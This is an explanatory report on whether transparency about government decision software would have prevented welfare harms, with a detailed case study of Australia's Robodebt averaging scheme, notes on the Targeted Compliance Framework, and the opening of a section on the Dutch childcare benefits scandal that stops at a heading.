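# Would Model Transparency Have Prevented the Harms of Automated Welfare and Benefits Systems?

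## How automated benefit systems decide, and how to test whether transparency would have helped

Automated decision-making in welfare means using software to make all or most of a decision about a person's benefit, such as whether they qualify, how much they receive, whether to investigate them for fraud, or whether they owe money back. Much of this software involves no artificial intelligence in the usual sense. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an Australian Senate inquiry, notes that agencies were automating decisions before AI arrived. A British minister has said that the Department for Work and Pensions used 58 automated technologies to process nearly 50 million benefit claims, according to the news site DIGIT. In a 27-country survey reported by the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich economies, only 40% of respondents thought that government use of AI to process and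 approve applications was good for the people applying.

Since about 2010, several automated benefit systems in Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere have led authorities to accuse claimants of fraud they had not committed, bill them for debts they did not owe, or cut their home care. A common response is to demand that governments disclose the algorithms. Whether disclosure would have stopped the harm varies by system and depends largely on where the fault was.

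### One claim, from application to recovery

A woman who loses her job might apply for a means-tested benefit, which depends on her income and savings. The World Bank (2025) describes benefit delivery as a chain from outreach and registration through eligibility checks to payment and continuing support. Agencies can use software at nearly every stage.

A claimant begins with an application. A chatbot may help her fill it in, and image recognition may sort the documents she uploads; Finland's social insurance institution uses both. She also has to prove who she is. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), by Philip Alston, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, treats identity checks as the first point where digital tools enter the welfare state. Its main example is Aadhaar, India's biometric register, which covers more than 1.2 billion people and which claimants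 must use to get their benefits.

In the next step, data matching, the authority compares what she wrote with records from elsewhere, such as her former employer's tax filings or a population register. Serbia's Social Card registry, which the government introduced in March 2022, combines claimants' data from a range of official databases and flags cases for a social worker to review. If a record is outdated or wrong, the error enters the claim at this step and carries into every later one.

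The program then works out whether she qualifies and for how much. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes one such calculation in Catalonia, where the law requires energy companies to keep supplying poor households that cannot pay. Each month the company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. An official uploads the list, and the system fetches each household's social and economic data, checks the data against fixed criteria, and produces a pre-filled report on eligibility. Before automation, an estimated more than half of eligible households missed out, largely because the procedure was so laborious, so this kind of software can bring real benefits.

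Her claim may also receive a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Officials use these scores to choose whom to investigate.

Then she gets a notice. In CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme, the county must send a notice that gives the legal basis for approving, refusing, reducing or ending a benefit. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) observe in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that this notice is often the only visible justification for the decision. If it is vague, she has little basis for challenging the decision.

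After the notice, the system pays the claimant, or it opens a debt because a later data match suggests that the authority paid her too much. She can appeal, but she may not know that. Human Rights Watch found that many applicants to Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan, did not know they could appeal. If she loses or never appeals, the authority deducts the money from later payments or takes it from her bank account. Software can carry out this step too. Government News reported that the debt-collection agency of New South Wales used an automated system to seize money from people's bank accounts, though for unpaid fines rather than benefit debts.

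An official may be involved at any point in this chain. The Parliament of Australia chapter counts software as automated decision-making if it decides alone, produces an interim assessment, recommends an outcome, guides the official through the facts and law, or gathers some of the facts. Having a human involved protects claimants less than it might seem to. A briefing on digital welfare by Amnesty International (2024) reports that Serbian social workers told claimants the "new system" had decided. Some of the workers said they had no technical means of overriding it, and others feared punishment if they tried.

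### Three kinds of software

Here, "model" means the part of a system that turns data about a person into a score, category or amount, whether someone wrote it by hand or a computer learned it from past cases. The definition is deliberately broad because opening "the algorithm" means quite different things for different models. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what officials, auditors and citizens can do with them. Three kinds matter for benefits.

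The oldest and most common automated systems in benefit administration apply fixed rules written by hand. Programmers translate a statute or policy into instructions, such as paying a set amount if household income is below a threshold. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN all work this way. The same inputs always give the same result, which in principle makes the outcome easy to check. But thousands of rules may interact, and even a rule that anyone can read may have unintended effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six continuous months of unemployment. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

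A formula fitted to past data replaces the programmer's judgement with a calculation. In the simplest version, linear regression, the output is

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where each $x$ is a recorded fact about the person (whether she can dress without help, say) and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted quantity, perhaps hours of care. A statistician chooses the weights $b$ so that the formula reproduces past cases as closely as possible. Anyone who has the weights and the person's answers can redo the sum on paper. What the sum cannot reveal is whether the past cases were any good. A close relative, logistic regression, underlies the tool with which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can read off which facts push a family's score up.

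Learned risk scores, like the previous kind of system, are often fitted to past data, so the two differ partly in how they are used. A risk score indicates how suspicious a case looks, and the data behind it usually come from earlier investigations. Some scores come from a regression as easy to read as Allegheny's. Others come from methods such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Even experts cannot usefully trace how those methods reach a score, so auditors have to test them from outside by changing the inputs and observing the output.

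Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a further distinction, between facts about a claimant and inferences from how similar people have behaved. A mismatch between the wage she reports and the wage her employer reports is a fact about her, while a risk score is an inference. Rules written by hand can also produce such inferences, for instance by adding points for living in a certain kind of household, so people can come under suspicion because of their group even when the model is simple.

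### What "transparency" can mean

People who call for transparency may want the source code, a reason for the decision that they can understand, or the minutes of meetings where people ignored warnings. It helps to distinguish these from one another and from the power to get a decision changed.

| Term | Meaning | Benefit example |
|---|---|---|
| Model transparency | Outsiders can find out what the model takes in, how it calculates and what it puts out | An agency publishes the formula for weekly care hours, including the weights |
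| Interpretability | A person can follow how a model reaches its output, by its design or with the help of explanation methods | A caseworker traces a high risk score to two late income reports |
| Institutional transparency | Disclosure of what surrounds the model: its legal basis, error rates, internal warnings and lost appeals | A ministry publishes the share of its debt notices that tribunals overturn |
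| Contestability | An affected person can challenge a decision with evidence before someone able to change it | A claimant shows her payslips to a reviewer who can cancel the debt |
| Redress | Correction of a wrong decision and repair of the damage it did | The agency cancels the debt, refunds what it took and compensates her for the flat she lost |
| Systemic correction | A change to the rule or system for everyone affected, prompted by errors found in individual cases | After several claimants win on the same point, the agency rewrites the rule and reopens all the files |

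Transparency, interpretability and redress do not always occur together. If an agency posts a random forest online, the model is transparent but still not interpretable. A secret one-line rule is interpretable, but only to the few people who have seen it. An agency can also grant redress to every claimant who sues while leaving the rule in place for everyone else.

Automation widens that last gap. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that a frontline official could once soften a rule for a particular person, but that softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in American food benefits, similarly treats fairness and accuracy as properties of how the whole system performs, and holds that rare individual appeals cannot secure them.

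### Four places where the harm can arise

An opaque model does harm when the people affected can't tell why it produced a result and so mistake an error for a correct decision. Idaho cut disabled residents' support by 20–30% without explanation, and only a class action revealed how the system had calculated its figures.

A flawed rule is a different problem, since the software may do exactly what its designers wanted. *Due Process on Hold* mentions *Lyon*, a case in which an automated match imposed a requirement for food benefits beyond those in federal law. The remedy was to remove the match, which did not take a better or more transparent model.

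Harm can also come from shifting the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence or lose the dispute, onto claimants. In March 2023 a Serbian father of four, whom Amnesty International calls Bogdan, tried to renew his family's social assistance. Social workers told him he had too much money in the bank, about 770 euros, but he had no bank account. They could not tell him which account they meant, and said he had to obtain papers proving the record wrong. In India a faulty system listed living pensioners as dead, and they had to prove they were alive before their allowance resumed. Such proof is hard to get even for a claimant who knows exactly what happened. Amnesty International holds that the state must bear the burden of proof when it accuses someone of benefit fraud.

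The remaining source is a missing or ineffective appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes three ways an appeal can fail: the person has evidence but nowhere to take it, a forum exists but no standards bind the reviewer, or the claimant wins but nobody corrects the record.

### The argument over transparency

The case for opening models starts from the idea that a person who cannot find out why she lost her benefit will struggle to say what was wrong with the decision. Alston wrote that without transparency about whether automated systems exist and how they work, the rights to contest a decision and to obtain a remedy are "illusory" (quoted in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025). Campaigners also demanded this transparency in a Human Rights Watch statement (2019). In the Australian inquiry, the Council of Social Service asked for reasons that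 are technically accurate and that claimants can understand, along with a fair opportunity to challenge them.

A fault that outsiders cannot see is also likely to last longer, because only the agency or its contractor can find it, and neither has much incentive to look. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives Idaho as an example. The American Civil Liberties Union and its experts had to reverse-engineer the system during long litigation before they could show that many of its determinations were essentially arbitrary. Such secrecy is often a choice. When Amnesty International asked Serbia's labour ministry how the Social Card registry worked, the ministry refused to say, citing intellectual property.

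The rival view is that the worst systems were simple and that people inside government already knew what was wrong with them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used rule-based checks and wrongly accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their income, according to Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty International report finds automated risk-profiling systems breach human rights*. Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, report that the American state eligibility systems typically failed because programmers had coded rules incorrectly or because the software distorted the policy. If most cases are like these, research on interpreting complicated models would not have helped most victims, who needed someone with the power and the duty to stop the system.

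Stewart's study of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in seven fields, including government benefits, offers some quantitative support for this view. It identifies the main obstacle in each case. Opacity was the main obstacle in only 7% of cases, while lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in about three quarters. In those cases, people had an explanation, or could have had one, but could not check it. For example, someone who is told that an investigator called because her risk score was 0.73 still cannot tell whether that score is right.

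It is easy to read too much into the 7% figure, though. Stewart counts the model's logic as one form of evidence, alongside the input data and comparable cases, so opening the model would have helped quite a lot in some of the cases in the large category. A single researcher also coded all the cases, and benefits make up only part of the sample. The study is good evidence that an explanation alone seldom suffices, but much weaker evidence that the model's inner workings do not matter.

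### The prevention test

To say that transparency would have prevented a harm is to assert a chain of events, and each link can fail. Four questions cover the chain:

1. Would disclosure have shown the fault?
2. To whom would it have shown it?
3. Could those people have acted on it?
4. Would their action have changed the system for others?

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant. The result also depends on what the agency discloses. The same case can fail the test for model transparency but pass it for institutional transparency, for example when the formula looks harmless but the large number of lost appeals does not.

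The unlawful food-benefit match is a fairly easy case. Model transparency probably would have helped, assuming the rule was hard to find beforehand. If the agency had published the rule from the start, anyone who compared it with the federal statute could have seen the extra requirement. Few claimants would have done so, but a legal aid lawyer might have, and could then have sued. A court order against the match would have helped every household that the match would otherwise have excluded. But if the rule was public all along, publishing it did not prevent the harm.

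Bogdan's case gets the opposite answer to the first question. He would have learned from a full technical description of the Social Card registry that it collects data from government databases and flags discrepancies, but the fault was in a single entry about him. To challenge that entry, he needed access to his own file, so that he could see the entry and the name of the bank. Even then, he would have faced social workers who believed they could not override the system. If one of them had found a way to correct his file, the registry would have stayed the same for the other people, possibly thousands, who lost assistance after the law took effect. Published error rates might have done more, if a court or parliament had been willing to act on them.

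Advocates of disclosure tend to skip the third question. A claimant with no money for rent, a caseworker who fears a reprimand and an auditor with statutory powers can read the same document but differ greatly in what they can do with it.

### What scandals cannot show

Nearly everything known about these failures comes from inquiries, court cases, audits and investigative reporting, which all begin after somebody has noticed a problem. A model that underpays people, or sends investigators disproportionately to one group, may never produce a scandal if nobody outside can see it. This selection problem biases the evidence against the case for transparency, because the harms that opacity hides best are missing from the record. Stewart makes the same point about the 7%, noting that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that people who do not know why they lost may never realise they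 have a claim.

Correcting for this would require a full list of the systems in use, and nobody has one. The ombudsman of New South Wales mapped automated decision-making across the state's public sector and listed 275 systems in use or planned. Participation was voluntary because agencies had no specific duty to report, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Ombudsman maps agencies' use of ADM*. In Britain, Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch complained in July 2025 that the benefits department was shielding its use of AI from scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*.

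An inquiry's methods may also bias its findings. A commission that can summon witnesses and read internal email is well placed to discover an ignored warning, but it would need the data, the model and a statistician to discover that a risk score is wrong more often for one group than another. Findings of institutional failure may be common partly because inquiries are well equipped to detect it.

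No document can settle whether transparency would have prevented a harm, because the question is about something that did not happen. The best available evidence is indirect, such as what people did when they learned of the fault, or what changed after a court forced the disclosure of a model. The answer also depends on timing. Disclosure before launch might have stopped a scheme, while the same disclosure three years in might only have shortened it, though that would still matter a great deal to the people billed in the fourth year.

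The four sources of harm also overlap. Amnesty International found that in both Serbia and the Netherlands, secrecy about data and reasoning made appeals harder and pushed the burden of proof onto claimants and the organisations that helped them. Making the model transparent in such a case removes one cause of harm and weakens two others, though nobody can measure by how much. For any single system, we can therefore judge only how likely it is that transparency would have helped, and careful readers of the same inquiry report may reasonably disagree.

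## Australia's Robodebt: a simple averaging rule without legal basis

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to bill current and former benefit recipients for supposed overpayments. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency, Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses.

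Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. There was almost no model to disclose, so the scheme is a hard case for the view that model transparency is the main remedy.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefit recipients told Centrelink what they had earned each fortnight, and Centrelink paid them less for that fortnight if they had earned more than a set amount. But the tax office had only annual figures from employers.

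According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, the program averaged a person's annual pay over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

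Take an invented example with a simplified income test. A student earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then stops working and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit. The test ignores the first A$400 a fortnight and removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Averaging gives:

$$\text{imputed income per fortnight} = \frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

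$$\text{debt} = 13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 400) = 3{,}900$$

She owes nothing, but the department bills her for A$3,900.

Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose a man claims benefit all year, earns A$800 in every other fortnight and reports none of it. Under the same test he owes A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. His average is A$400, exactly the amount that the test ignores, so the program finds no debt at all. (Michigan's unemployment agency spread income in a similar way.)

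Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) cites research by the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, which found from the department's own data that fewer than one in ten recipients had such steady earnings. Whiteford, who also wrote a report for the royal commission, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that averaging worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

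Officials rarely used averaging before 2015. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the royal commission's findings, explains that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the recipient's earnings had been regular. Averaging was legitimate with that evidence. Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records led a staff member to review the file. Under Robodebt, a mismatch that the recipient failed to disprove was enough to raise a debt.

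The department had legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, but it left that work to recipients, some of whom had to account for wages from as far back as 2010–11. It deducted debts from the payments of people still on benefits. Former recipients could lose their tax refunds or hear from debt collectors, who worked on commission.

The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Not all of them paid. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them, and Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion,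 but it saved about A$406 million and spent A$971 million on running the scheme and then winding it back.

### What recipients could see

The department first wrote to recipients about discrepancies between their reported income and the tax office's figures, and directed them to an online portal. Carney says the department at one stage deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its debt notices, and argues that the aim was to keep people away from staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in 2017 that the department had not clearly explained aspects of the system to recipients or to its own employees.

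So a recipient could see that two figures differed and that she had to do something about it. She had no way of knowing how unreliable the department's method was. In 2014 officials had compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the averaged amounts were different. (The digest does not give the size of the errors, so some may have been small.)

In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, a much higher share than officials had assumed in the budget. The department still defended averaging as a "last resort", but it used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts over the three financial years from mid-2017.

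The averaging method soon became public knowledge. By December 2016 recipients, journalists and welfare groups were publicly attacking the scheme, and the royal commission said it "did not take a genius" to see why averages would mislead. In January 2017 the department's secretary, its most senior official, told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income, which the commission found to be false. The minister for human services used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

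The department then added a manual step before any averaging and suspended averaging in unfinished cases for some months, but it did not abandon the method. From 2017, a human was involved in the process, but the debts were still unlawful.

### What the lawyers advised and what Cabinet read

The legal fault was harder to see from outside. Australian social security law bases entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of those earnings. Carney explains that the department also reversed the burden of proof.

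Late in 2014, before the scheme existed, a lawyer at Social Services advised that a debt calculated from smoothed annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 another official there strongly advised against the proposal.

According to the Attorney-General's Department digest, a Human Services official responded by removing "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The version Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 mentioned a need for new legislation, but a reader could not easily tell that averaging was the reason.

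The proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March contained neither point. Officials wrote that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The royal commission, quoted in the law journal LSJ, found that the proposal did not mention any legal impediment. It concluded that ministers who had not worked on the plan were likely to have been misled.

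Another chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when the Ombudsman opened an investigation and asked about the legal basis for averaging. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice. It had meanwhile obtained a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, a view the royal commission considered plainly wrong. When it eventually handed over both opinions, it falsely said that Human Services had adjusted its plans in response to the concerns in the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman did not independently examine whether the scheme was lawful and gave substantial weight to an assurance from the head of Social Services that it was. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report in their defence.

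### Hundreds of lost appeals

A recipient who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside the department's decision and direct it to decide again. Social security appeals began in the tribunal's first tier, which heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. In 2016 its members began rejecting debts based on averages.

The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017 from Terry Carney, a University of Sydney law professor who had sat part-time on the tribunal for almost forty years. He also wrote the two 2026 articles cited here, so he is not a detached observer. Carney found that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. He ruled against the scheme four more times that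 year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

A lawyer at Human Services reviewed the March ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for appeal. The official in charge of the appeals branch, who had never read the ruling, later accepted that declining to appeal amounted to admitting it was correct. According to The New Daily, she said a branch of 400 people could not read all of the roughly 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

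The department therefore accepted defeat in individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have moved the dispute to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. After another adverse ruling in May 2018, at least one government lawyer noted that an appeal would expose the question of illegality and undermine the "whole approach" of the scheme. Social Services had begun an appeal in that case but discontinued it.

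Sources differ slightly on how many cases the department lost. According to the Canberra Times, the royal commission's report gives a figure of 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services after a change of government, told parliament the figure was 424, according to the transcript in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The commission published a corrected edition four days after the original, which may account for the difference, though neither source explains it. On either count, the department lost about four in five of the cases in which the tribunal ruled on averaging.

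It won the other 114. Holmes found that the members who accepted averaging in those cases, unlike Carney, had not considered the relevant provisions of the law. Secrecy probably contributed, because the department did not tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings or its decision not to contest them, and the members had no published decisions to consult. According to Shorten, in more than 500 cases government lawyers never argued that any law permitted what the department was doing.

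These appeals also produced only about 545 decisions, roughly one for every 1,450 of the 794,000 debts. Even if every appellant had won, the appeals would have cancelled almost none of the total unless the department applied the rulings to other people.

One sign of trouble was public at the time. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported that the tribunal had set aside 960 Centrelink debt decisions in a year when people lodged 2,699 appeals. Those figures covered every kind of debt, so readers could tell that Centrelink made many mistakes, but not that one method was responsible for a large group of them or that a tribunal member had found that method unlawful.

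The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017. The royal commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was glad to have left, because it freed him to criticise the scheme publicly months sooner.

### How averaging ended

In April 2018 Carney published an article arguing that the debts had no legal foundation. Staff at Social Services read it, and some pressed for outside advice. That August, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the department draft advice concluding that the law did not permit this use of averaging. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and it did nothing with the draft for more than a year while Human Services continued to raise debts.

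Litigation finally forced the government to address whether the scheme was legal. On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and within a week the department had recalculated it. The royal commission concluded that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on the scheme's legality. In March the government's own solicitors advised, again in draft, that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Human Services took another five months to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion on the whole scheme.

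That opinion arrived on 24 September 2019 and confirmed that the department could not base debts on averages alone. The minister did not learn of it until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

By then another recipient, Deanna Amato, had also sued, and the government's lawyers had advised that it had no properly arguable defence. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made orders in Amato's favour. The department had lacked any probative evidence for the debt, so its decision was legally "irrational", a term courts use for decisions that no reasonable view of the evidence can support. The government had conceded the case, so it never defended averaging at trial.

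Lawyers for other recipients had begun a class action on the day of the minister's announcement, and the government settled it in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the government also reduced to zero all debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. Carney puts the amount the government had to repay or write off at A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and brought total redress to between A$2.3 billion and A$2.4 billion.

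### Whether disclosure would have ended it sooner

The prevention test gives different answers for the formula and for the documents around it.

Publishing the formula would easily have passed the first question, since anyone who understands an average can see what happens to a student who works for half the year. It would probably not have passed the fourth. By January 2017 the public understood the method well enough to condemn it, and the government kept using it for nearly three more years. Publication in 2015 might have worked better, before ministers had staked their reputations on the scheme and counted on its savings, but the government's behaviour in 2017 gives little reason to think that likely.

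Publishing the 2014 legal advice, the internal accuracy test and the tribunal rulings would have made that criticism much stronger. The government could tell people who objected to averaging that it was a long-standing practice, but it would have struggled to do so if its own lawyers' warning and its growing number of tribunal defeats had been public.

Ministers were perhaps the most important people who had not been shown the legal advice. The royal commission thought that if Social Services had been obliged to attach the advice to its budget proposal, other ministers might have asked what had changed since the lawyers objected. Nothing of substance had, so disclosure to a few ministers in March 2015 might have prevented the scheme entirely. Informing one minister was evidently not enough, because Morrison had already signed a brief that mentioned the need for legislation and still took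 a proposal that contradicted it to Cabinet.

If the tribunal rulings had been published, they would have reached people with stronger reasons to act. Tribunal members could have followed Carney's reasoning, and legal aid lawyers could have used it to prepare a test case. Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, the scheme might have caught only a few hundred people. That seems too optimistic, because the department had already been sending automated letters for months when he made his first ruling. His other claim, that a public defeat on appeal could have halted the scheme, is more plausible.

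About nine and a half months passed between Masterton's application and the end of averaging. If someone had brought a similar case as soon as Carney ruled in March 2017, and the government had resisted for about as long, averaging would have ended around the start of 2018, nearly two years earlier than it did. This rough estimate assumes that a claimant could have found a lawyer quickly and that the government would not have avoided a ruling by cancelling the debt.

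There is some evidence against this. Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, set out the legal case against the scheme at a conference in July 2017, and a Human Services lawyer emailed colleagues a summary while Hanks was still speaking. Carney's article was available from April 2018, but neither it nor the speech stopped the scheme. However, an academic or a barrister can only offer an opinion. A tribunal ruling binds the department in the case at hand, and the government cannot easily dismiss its own lawyers' advice as a critic's view.

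A more serious difficulty is that the government might have responded to exposure by changing the law. The 2014 advice was that averaging would need legislation, and in 2016 parliament did pass an act that removed a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts. A statute permitting averaged debts would have made them lawful, and the student in the example would still have owed A$3,900. It is unclear whether parliament would have passed such a law after an open debate about its effects.

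Publishing the formula alone would probably have achieved little. Publishing it with the legal advice and the tribunal losses would more likely than not have ended the scheme at least a year earlier, mainly by helping a court, the Ombudsman or Cabinet to use powers they already had.

### What the inquiries recommended and found

The royal commission grouped only two of its 57 recommendations under automated decision-making. In one, it recommended a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to "business rules and algorithms". In the other, it recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Most of the other recommendations concern people and institutions.

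| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Treatment of recipients, and consultation with advocates and frontline staff | 13 |
| Government lawyers | 13 |
| The public service | 8 |
| The budget process | 6 |
| The appeals tribunal | 5 |
| The Ombudsman | 5 |
| Data matching | 2 |
| Automated decision-making | 2 |
| Debt recovery | 2 |
| Secrecy of Cabinet documents | 1 |

The count is a rough guide to what Holmes thought mattered, since it depends on how she divided her chapters. Several recommendations in other groups also concern transparency, but of institutions. Holmes recommended that departments attach legal advice to budget proposals, bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and document why they leave any legal advice in draft. She also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions with significant conclusions of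 law.

In its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted, fully or in principle, "all 56 recommendations". The commission made 56 numbered recommendations and an unnumbered one, which was to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information law. The government's total therefore appears to omit the proposal that would have done the most to let outsiders read a document like the misleading one of March 2015.

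Holmes also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission questioned more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

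The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its own hearings could not be used in a criminal trial. It made no recommendations, saying the government had already implemented the royal commission's reforms to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Both officials found to have acted corruptly had misled another public body that might have stopped the scheme had it known the facts.

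Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law on automated decisions on the day the NACC released its Robodebt findings (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). Carney has tested the newer reforms against a hypothetical repeat of the scandal and considers them better at addressing individual grievances than systemic harm.

### Automated penalties for job seekers

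A second Australian system supports Carney's concern. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory activities. Job seekers use a phone app to report their activities, and the app shows their standing as green, orange or red. After a first breach, the government suspends the person's payment, then restores and back-pays it once they comply. People who persistently breach the requirements can lose half of a payment, then all of it, and eventually the benefit itself.

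Carney recounts that in August 2025 the Ombudsman found the government was running this system contrary to law. Parliament had replaced a mandatory penalty with a discretionary one, which required an official to consider all of a person's circumstances, but nobody had programmed the change into the software. The software also started a 28-day period for getting back in touch with an employment provider on the day of the missed contact, rather than when the person first received notice, as the law required. This error put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their benefit. Deloitte, the consulting firm the government had hired to check the system, could not give an assurance that any aspect of it complied with the law.

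In one quarter, 194,670 of the 641,135 people with compulsory activities had a payment suspended. The government later pays them the suspended money, but the Ombudsman warned that even a short gap can be catastrophic for someone living below the poverty line.

Model transparency would have been more useful here than in Robodebt. The faults were in the program's instructions, and a welfare lawyer comparing them with the statute might have noticed that one had no step for discretion and another counted time from the wrong day. Recipients were unlikely to work this out from an app with three colours. The royal commission's call for access to business rules directly addresses this kind of fault.

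The government paused the most severe penalties for more than two years. More than 80,000 payments were cancelled under the relevant rules in the year before the pause, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The government brought the penalties back on 26 October 2026. The employment department said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training, according to Brookes's *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026). Welfare groups on the department's advisory panel replied that it had not shown how these changes would prevent further unlawful decisions.

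## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a risk model and an all-or-nothing repayment rule

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, arose from how the Netherlands administered its childcare allowance between 2005 and 2019. The Tax and Customs Administration treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, many over small gaps in their paperwork, and made them repay a full year's allowance or more. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

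The huge debts in the scandal came from a repayment rule, although people often blame a discriminatory algorithm. The rule took away a parent's whole allowance if she had fallen slightly short in her own payments. The tax administration used the algorithm only to choose which applications to check, and an anti-fraud team separately investigated childcare agencies along with all the parents who used them. A parent could lose her allowance under the rule even if the algorithm had never selected her.

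### How the allowance worked

Dutch parents pay a childcare agency or childminder, and the state gives them an allowance towards the cost. The allowance is larger for parents with lower incomes, but all parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. The tax administration's Benefits department pays the allowance in advance and settles the final amount later.

The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) presents the findings of a parliamentary inquiry that heard ministers and senior officials under oath. The inquiry found that the department's computer system was so inadequate until 2011 that staff could check claims only after awarding the benefit, sometimes five years later. By then a parent might have trouble finding a bank statement or a signed contract.

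The law also gave officials no general power to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and includes the country's highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, essentially because the department had so many payments to make that it needed to process them mechanically. Parliament considered adding the clause but did not pursue it.

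In the spring of 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake Dutch addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action. The Benefits department received €25 million for extra checks, on the condition that it recouped the money every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly. This arrangement lasted until 2019 and gave the department a financial reason to find errors.

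### The risk classification model

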